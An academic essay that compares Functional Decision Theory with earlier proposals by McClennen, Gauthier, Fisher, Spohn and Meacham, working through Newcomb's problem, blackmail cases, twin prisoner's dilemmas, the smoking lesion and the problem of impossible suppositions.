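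McClennen cares that the plan does better by both sets of preferences. According to Adrian Piper's *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen wants a plan that the agent can defend both when she makes it and when she has to act on it. A resolute hitchhiker can defend paying the driver at both times, because even in the city she is glad she had a plan that got her there. An agent who planned to refuse blackmail and then receives a demand probably can't defend refusing, because by then she would be better off if she had never made the plan. McClennen therefore seems to side with Gauthier's later view against FDT.

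Resolute choice, as McClennen usually presents it, also requires an earlier plan. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as an advantage of FDT that agents need no foresight or earlier planning and can "adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly". But McClennen had also considered an agent who never resolved anything. In a footnote in his 1990 book, which Piper cites, he accepts that she could still treat as relevant what she would have resolved if she had considered the matter. The FDT agent reasons in nearly the same way in front of the transparent boxes. Piper thinks McClennen's idea follows only if resolute choice no longer has to be justified by its benefits, and McClennen resists separating the two.

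Neither version relies on anything like subjunctive dependence. Resolution coordinates one person's earlier and later choices, so it does not help twins in separate rooms who have made no plan together.

### Fisher's theory and the variant FDT′

Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* revises Gauthier's early proposal, which Fisher thinks has important problems. He argues that his theory suits the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality better than CDT does. He does not think that intuitions about cases give any strong reason to prefer either theory to the other.

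Fisher evaluates dispositions from what he calls the critical point, roughly the last natural opportunity to shape them before the choice. In Newcomb's problem, that point comes before the prediction. A disposition to take only the opaque box leads the predictor to fill it. One-boxing is therefore rational because it expresses the best disposition. In the smoking lesion, no disposition the agent could acquire would affect the lesion, so she smokes. Fisher gets the two verdicts that Yudkowsky and Soares present as the first success of FDT. Unlike Gauthier in 1994 or McClennen, he does not require the agent to have made a plan.

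FDT′ is close to Fisher's proposal. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this variant because it still requires impossible suppositions, but in their argument they hold fixed that the predictor examined the agent's actual function. Fisher's agent can instead suppose that she had a different disposition at the critical point, in which case the predictor would have examined a different kind of agent and predicted accordingly. This is also a natural way to understand Schwarz's suggestion, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, that the agent suppose something about the kind of agent she is.

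Fisher's answer fails when the agent's disposition has no influence on the prediction. Suppose the predictor recorded the state of the universe a billion years ago and used it to predict what the agent would do. Nothing that shaped her dispositions during her lifetime could have changed that record, so if the critical point falls within her lifetime, Fisher's agent takes both boxes. An FDT agent takes one, because the prediction still depends on what her decision function outputs. Fisher could move the critical point back and consider the dispositions of whatever produced the agent, but this hardly seems a natural opportunity for shaping the agent's own dispositions.

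The prisoner's dilemma between twins raises the same difficulty. An agent who supposes that she is disposed to cooperate must hold fixed either her twin's disposition or the likeness between them. She defects if she holds her twin's disposition fixed and cooperates if she holds the likeness fixed, and both suppositions are possible. She needs a reason to hold the likeness fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the reason that both choices are outputs of a single function. Fisher's theory offers no such reason if it considers only the effects of dispositions.

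### Whether a good disposition makes an act rational

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, groups Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham as philosophers who wanted a closer connection between rationality and success than standard decision theory provides. He compares decision theory to testing a medicine. If an experimenter varies only the act in Newcomb's problem and leaves the contents of the boxes alone, two-boxers get $1,000 more. But one-boxing theories earn about a million if the experimenter varies the agent's whole decision theory and lets the predictor respond to it. This second result also holds for transparent boxes. Greene thinks causal decision theorists can accept it, since it concerns the causal effects of having a theory. His classification fits the aim of the FDT paper well, and suggests that philosophers had been pursuing that aim for about three decades. In the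 twin prisoner's dilemma, however, a strictly causal experiment that changed one twin's theory and left the other's alone would favour defection.

Many philosophers accept that people benefit from holding such theories but deny that the acts the theories recommend are rational. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) imagines two people on a desert island. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other, who protects herself by becoming someone who ignores threats. One day, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. Parfit thinks her disposition was worth acquiring, but that it would be irrational to act on it now and die.

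Gauthier at first accepted that someone disposed to ignore threats should ignore one even if she will die for refusing to give up a coconut. According to Parfit, Gauthier later replied that nobody need stick to a disposition once she knows that it has made her life go worse. Parfit then supposes that the disposition had once saved her life. It has still done her more good than harm, so Gauthier's revised view again requires her to die for a coconut. Gauthier could say that a disposition justifies an act only while having that disposition is useful, but then he could no longer defend keeping a promise that one could secretly and safely break.

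FDT is open to the same objection, and for the coconut it gives Gauthier's original answer. If the man with the bomb reads her well and seldom lapses, her function does best by outputting a refusal, so she refuses and dies. FDT does avoid the objection in a more extreme example of Parfit's, in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees him take it and realizes that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view, as Parfit understands it, even this is rational, since it results from a useful disposition. An FDT agent would ask what depends on the output "burn the manuscripts", and would find that nothing good depends on it, because the drug is what convinced the robber.

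Gauthier's main reply is that his opponents make rationality self-defeating. On their account, an agent who wants her life to go well must sometimes try to outwit her own reason, and he sees no point in accepting this when another account avoids it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly that a correct decision theory should recommend its own use, while CDT recommends that agents stop following it in future problems. They ask whether CDT's defenders would hide decision theory textbooks from people they love. Parfit answers that a self-interested person can consistently try to acquire useful dispositions and still regard some of the resulting acts as irrational. He adds that believing Gauthier's theory might even be in her interest, but that this would not be evidence that it is true.

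A causalist can come quite close to FDT while keeping Parfit's distinction. She could resolve now to do, in any future case, whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do. That resolution would supply the plan McClennen's agent needs, even for cases she has never thought of. She would pay the driver and leave the $1,000 in the transparent box, and she could still call both acts irrational. But she would have no causal reason to extend the resolution to a predictor who had finished examining her before she made it, so she would still take both boxes in that case.

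## Spohn and Meacham on prediction and policy

A causalist who wants to call one-boxing itself rational, and not just the disposition to one-box, needs a causal route from her decision to the prediction. Spohn (2012) offers one in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but he came to find the usual complaint that irrationality is rewarded "self-pitying". His article appeared online in *Synthese* in 2011, six years before the FDT paper.

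### From an ordinary graph to a reflexive one

Spohn starts from the graph a standard causalist would draw, whose three nodes are the act, the prediction and the money. Arrows run from the act and the prediction to the money, but no arrow joins the act and the prediction. No arrow points into the act either, because the agent treats it as hers to choose and gives it no probability while she deliberates. The prediction therefore has the same probability whatever she does, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one.

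He then adds a node for the decision situation, the complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention to act. An agent can think about the causes of her own acts just as she thinks about the causes of other people's. A graph with this node is "reflexive" because it includes her own deliberation. One arrow runs from the decision situation to the act. The graph must also account for the predictor's success, and since neither the act nor the prediction causes the other, they must have a common cause.

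The philosopher Ellery Eells had placed this cause further back, in some unidentified factor that influences both the prediction and the decision situation. On his graph the agent should still take both boxes, because she knows what decision situation she is in and so learns nothing more from her act about that factor or the prediction.

Spohn's "shamefully simple" suggestion is that the decision situation is itself the common cause. In his graph, arrows run from it to both the act and the prediction. By deciding on one box, the agent makes it likely that the predictor will fill the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she compares an expected $990,000 for one-boxing with $11,000 for two-boxing, as an FDT agent does. Every arrow is causal and points forward in time. When Spohn deletes the decision node to get back to an ordinary graph, a "shadow arrow" remains from the act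 to the prediction. This arrow reflects their common cause, not backwards causation.

The idea works best for the toxin puzzle, where the agent earns her money by intending tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow. Her decision tonight causes both the brain scanner's reading and the drinking, so a causalist should decide to drink. For Spohn, deciding includes refusing to reconsider in the morning. But in Newcomb's problem, the agent may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has finished. Spohn answers that a rational agent was committed to one box all along and discovers this when she deliberates, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered the question. He concedes that "this may be the weak part" of his account. Schwarz describes the proposal as advice to bind oneself in advance, but Spohn thinks being rational is enough.

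Spohn also recommends smoking in the usual version of the smoking lesion, with a gene in place of the lesion. If the gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, the graph is like Eells's and the agent should smoke. If the desire causes cancer by some route other than smoking, the graph is like Spohn's own, and the agent should neither smoke nor want to. In their conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares credit FDT with showing that one general rule can recommend both one-boxing and smoking, which Gibbard and Harper had denied. Spohn, whom they cite, had already published such a rule.

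### A mental state or a function

The FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem has the same shape as Spohn's. In both, arrows run from a single node at the top to the act and the prediction, and the agent chooses by setting that node. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar graph for a CDT agent they call Carl, with his "predisposition" at the top. Carl intervenes on his act, which cuts the act's link to the predisposition and so to the prediction. Spohn's agent is in effect Carl intervening on the predisposition instead of the act.

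Spohn's top node is a state of the agent's mind at a particular time, and it can affect a prediction only by helping to cause it. FDT's top node is the output of a mathematical function for certain inputs, and that output has no date or location. Since Spohn varies a mental cause, Soares and Fallenstein were a little generous in crediting him with the idea of varying an algorithm's output.

Spohn's node also combines the agent's desires with her decision, whereas FDT treats her desires as inputs to the function. Suppose again that the desire to smoke causes cancer, and that the decision does not. A different output of the function would not have prevented the cancer, so an FDT agent smokes, while Spohn's agent abstains.

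A larger disagreement appears when there is no causal link. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that humans and aliens discovered arithmetic separately and built the two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, so the machines need not share a relevant common cause. Two species could likewise arrive at the same decision theory independently. A human and an alien who had done so could then face the prisoner's dilemma from the FDT paper, in which each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

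Let *q* be the probability that the alien cooperates. On Spohn's graph no arrow runs from the human's decision situation to the alien's act, so *q* is the same whatever she decides. Cooperating is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more, so she defects. An FDT agent who believes that the alien computes the same function compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

Spohn's agent should usually defect against an ordinary psychological twin too. The twins may think alike because of shared genes and upbringing, but these influence both decisions, like Eells's hidden factor, and neither decision causes the other. The agent has a causal reason to cooperate only if her own decision influences both acts, for instance because someone copied her after she had decided.

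### Meacham's cohesive rule

Meacham (2010) reached a rule close to FDT by asking what agents lose when they cannot bind themselves. His first example in *Binding and Its Consequences* comes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces, first half of it, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units. She gains by accepting each piece, whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

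Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that binding is useful, not that standard decision theory is at fault. As Meacham interprets them, an agent who can bind herself has extra options, each of which leads directly to the outcome of a complete plan. He rejects their defence because an agent with those options faces a different problem, and a theory that does well in that problem may still give bad advice in the original one. The defence would work if no rule could avoid the disaster without binding, so he constructs rules that avoid it without binding.

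He also asks when a decision rule is self-recommending, a notion he takes from Skyrms. A rule is self-recommending if the policies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest. EDT is not self-recommending when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Its followers take both boxes and usually find one empty, although EDT ranks a policy of one-boxing higher beforehand. CDT is not self-recommending in Eve's case. Yudkowsky and Soares later made a similar demand of the correct decision theory.

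Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an agent does what the best policy prescribes for her situation, and she ranks policies by

$$\mathrm{CoEU}(CS) = \sum_i ic(w_i : CS)\cdot iu(w_i).$$

Here *CS* is a "comprehensive strategy", a policy that covers every decision problem she could face. The sum runs over the possible worlds *w*ᵢ. The function *iu* gives her initial utility for each world, and *ic* gives her initial credence in it on the assumption that she follows the strategy. Meacham finds it most attractive to treat the initial credences as those she ought to have with no evidence. The colon leaves open what kind of assumption she makes. The rule is evidential if the colon means conditional probability, and causal if it means asking what following the strategy would bring about.

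This is very close to the policy version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. In both, the agent uses her observations to find the relevant entry in a policy but not to judge the policy. Meacham points out that, unlike Gauthier's and McClennen's proposals, his rule requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares later counted this among FDT's advantages. Meacham is more cautious about his rule than they are about theirs. He introduces it as a counterexample to the claim that agents who can't bind themselves are led to disaster by every rule. In a footnote he calls such theories "of independent interest" and defends them against the complaint that an agent should rely on her current beliefs, but he accepts them only as far as their prescriptions are intuitively correct.

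### Blackmail judged from the start

The two theories agree about the FDT paper's blackmail case, in which the agent must pay $1,000 or lose $1,000,000. In the full version, which Yudkowsky and Soares call the mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer has written a program to publish information that incriminates both her and the agent. Once the program is running, only the agent's payment can stop it. CDT and EDT agents who receive the demand pay.

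A cohesive agent compares policies using her initial credences. At the paper's error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs her $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so she refuses even when holding the letter, just as an FDT agent does. Her initial probability of meeting a blackmailer doesn't matter, because it multiplies both costs.

On these figures, paying is the better policy only when the error rate is above 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the FDT agent pays if the chance of error is 0.011%, but refusing would then cost her only $110. They probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100.

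### Where cohesive choice and FDT separate

The causal version of Meacham's rule differs from FDT when the predictor's evidence predates anything the agent can affect. Meacham observes that a causal agent who could bind herself would still take both boxes if the predictor made the prediction before she was born. A causal cohesive agent does what she would have bound herself to do, so she also takes both.

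The same thing happens in the case Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, in which a researcher has a virus and a copy of the stock trader's original code. In the full version, after the researcher obtains the copy but before she decides whether to release the virus, the trader has a chance to rewrite itself so that it can never pay.

A trader that judges policies by their causal effects treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. If the copy would refuse, the researcher won't release the virus and the trader's policy makes no difference. If the copy would pay, she will release it, and a trader that refuses loses $150 million instead of $100 million. Paying is never worse and may save $50 million, so the trader does not rewrite itself to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a trader sure the copy would make the same choice as it does would spend $49 million to prevent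 someone else from rewriting it that way. An FDT trader treats its own choice and the copy's as a single output, so it refuses and loses nothing.

An evidential cohesive trader also refuses, because its policy is strong evidence of what the copy would do. For the same reason, an evidential cohesive agent takes one box when the predictor made the prediction before she was born, and she cooperates with the distant alien.

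The evidential version also avoids a standard objection to EDT. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, the trader sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the trader would pay her $100 million on request. She sends the request only if there is no scandal and the trader would pay, or there is a scandal and the trader would refuse. An EDT trader that receives the request pays, because refusing would mean that there is a scandal. Judged from the start, however, a policy of paying costs $100.2 million on average (0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million), while a policy of refusing costs $0.6 million. An evidential cohesive trader therefore refuses, as an FDT trader does. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version of this case, with termites instead of a scandal, to argue against EDT even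 for agents who know their own desires, but the argument does not apply to Meacham's evidential rule.

That rule and FDT do recommend different acts in the smoking lesion problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, abstaining indicates a 99% chance of avoiding cancer. An evidential agent therefore values abstaining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000. Choosing a policy at the outset doesn't help her, because a policy of abstaining is just as good evidence as the act.

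An FDT agent keeps the probability of the lesion, *p*, fixed and finds that smoking is worth *p* × $1,000 more than not smoking. The factor *p* appears because, in Yudkowsky and Soares's model, the lesion determines whether she likes smoking. She doesn't know whether she has the lesion, and the output she is choosing controls her act only if she has it.

The lesion case only weakly supports a distinction between the theories, since Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon it. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation. Their cosmic ray problem may distinguish the theories better. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise do, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she is almost certain that she will take the $1, taking the $100 is evidence of a ray and a net loss of $900,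 so an evidential agent takes the $1. An evidential cohesive agent does the same if she had this odd certainty from the start, whereas an FDT agent takes the $100.

| Case | Causal cohesive | Evidential cohesive | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail, 0.09% error | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Newcomb's problem, prediction before birth | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Retro blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
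| Distant alien with the same function | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |

Neither version of the cohesive rule matches FDT in every case. FDT requires a relation that holds between a program and its copy but not between a smoker and her lesion. Causation doesn't link the program to its copy, and evidence links the smoker to her lesion as well. Meacham comes closer in his footnote, where he considers coordinating different agents through a strategy that covers every possible agent. But if a selfish agent ranks such strategies by her own utilities alone, she will prefer one on which she defects and her twin cooperates. To rule out that strategy, she needs a reason to think that she and her twin must act alike.

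### Suppositions that cannot be true

FDT's reason is that both acts are outputs of one function, but to use this reason the agent has to suppose that the function had a different output. If the function outputs "one box", the agent has to suppose that it outputs "two boxes", which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 not being 7336. Spohn's agent supposes that she had decided differently, and Meacham's that she had followed another policy, both of which are possible.

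In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that there are no good models of such suppositions. Mathematicians sometimes suppose a falsehood, such as that there is a largest prime, but they do so to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. If FDT worked this way, supposing that it recommended two-boxing would imply that the opaque box was empty, that it contained a million dollars, and that it contained a round square.

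He has two further worries. The first is that an agent who makes the supposition presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, some of which entails that the supposition is false. Her degrees of belief would then violate the laws of probability. This casts doubt on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT can use Joyce's representation theorem, which derives expected utility maximization from axioms about preference and belief. The second worry is that it is unclear how much else changes under the supposition. If a different FDT output for one problem also meant a different output for another, an agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

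Soares already knew about the first of these difficulties. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for a policy that provably leads to it. In retro blackmail, it proves that refusing leads to no loss, so it selects refusal. But it can go wrong when it has to find the best choice for another program, such as one that always takes the smallest of three prizes. It can prove that the program does not take the middle prize, so it can also prove that if the program takes the middle prize, it gets the best outcome. It may therefore select the middle prize. The problem disappears when the procedure evaluates its own choices, but Soares and Fallenstein left open whether any satisfactory account of such reasoning exists.

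Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians can reason about the claim that the twin prime conjecture is false without knowing whether that claim is a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent only has to answer narrow questions, such as how someone's prediction would change if the output of the agent's function changed, and that people answer such questions fairly well.

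The comparison with mathematicians is not very convincing. Someone who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true can treat both answers as open, but an FDT agent may be almost certain of her own output and must still evaluate the alternative. The point about narrow questions is better, though it shows only that people have useful habits of thought and doesn't explain what makes their answers correct.

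Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT has a similar problem, because a deterministic agent can take only one act yet must imagine taking others. But imagining a different act does not require imagining that a mathematical truth is false. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that a causalist who considers one-boxing imagines a situation in which her decision function also outputs one-boxing.

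The FDT equation avoids all this only because it takes the graph as given. Pearl had explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no such method for the other arrows FDT needs. They call finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory. FDT adds those arrows to Spohn's graph, so the most original part of the theory is the least developed.
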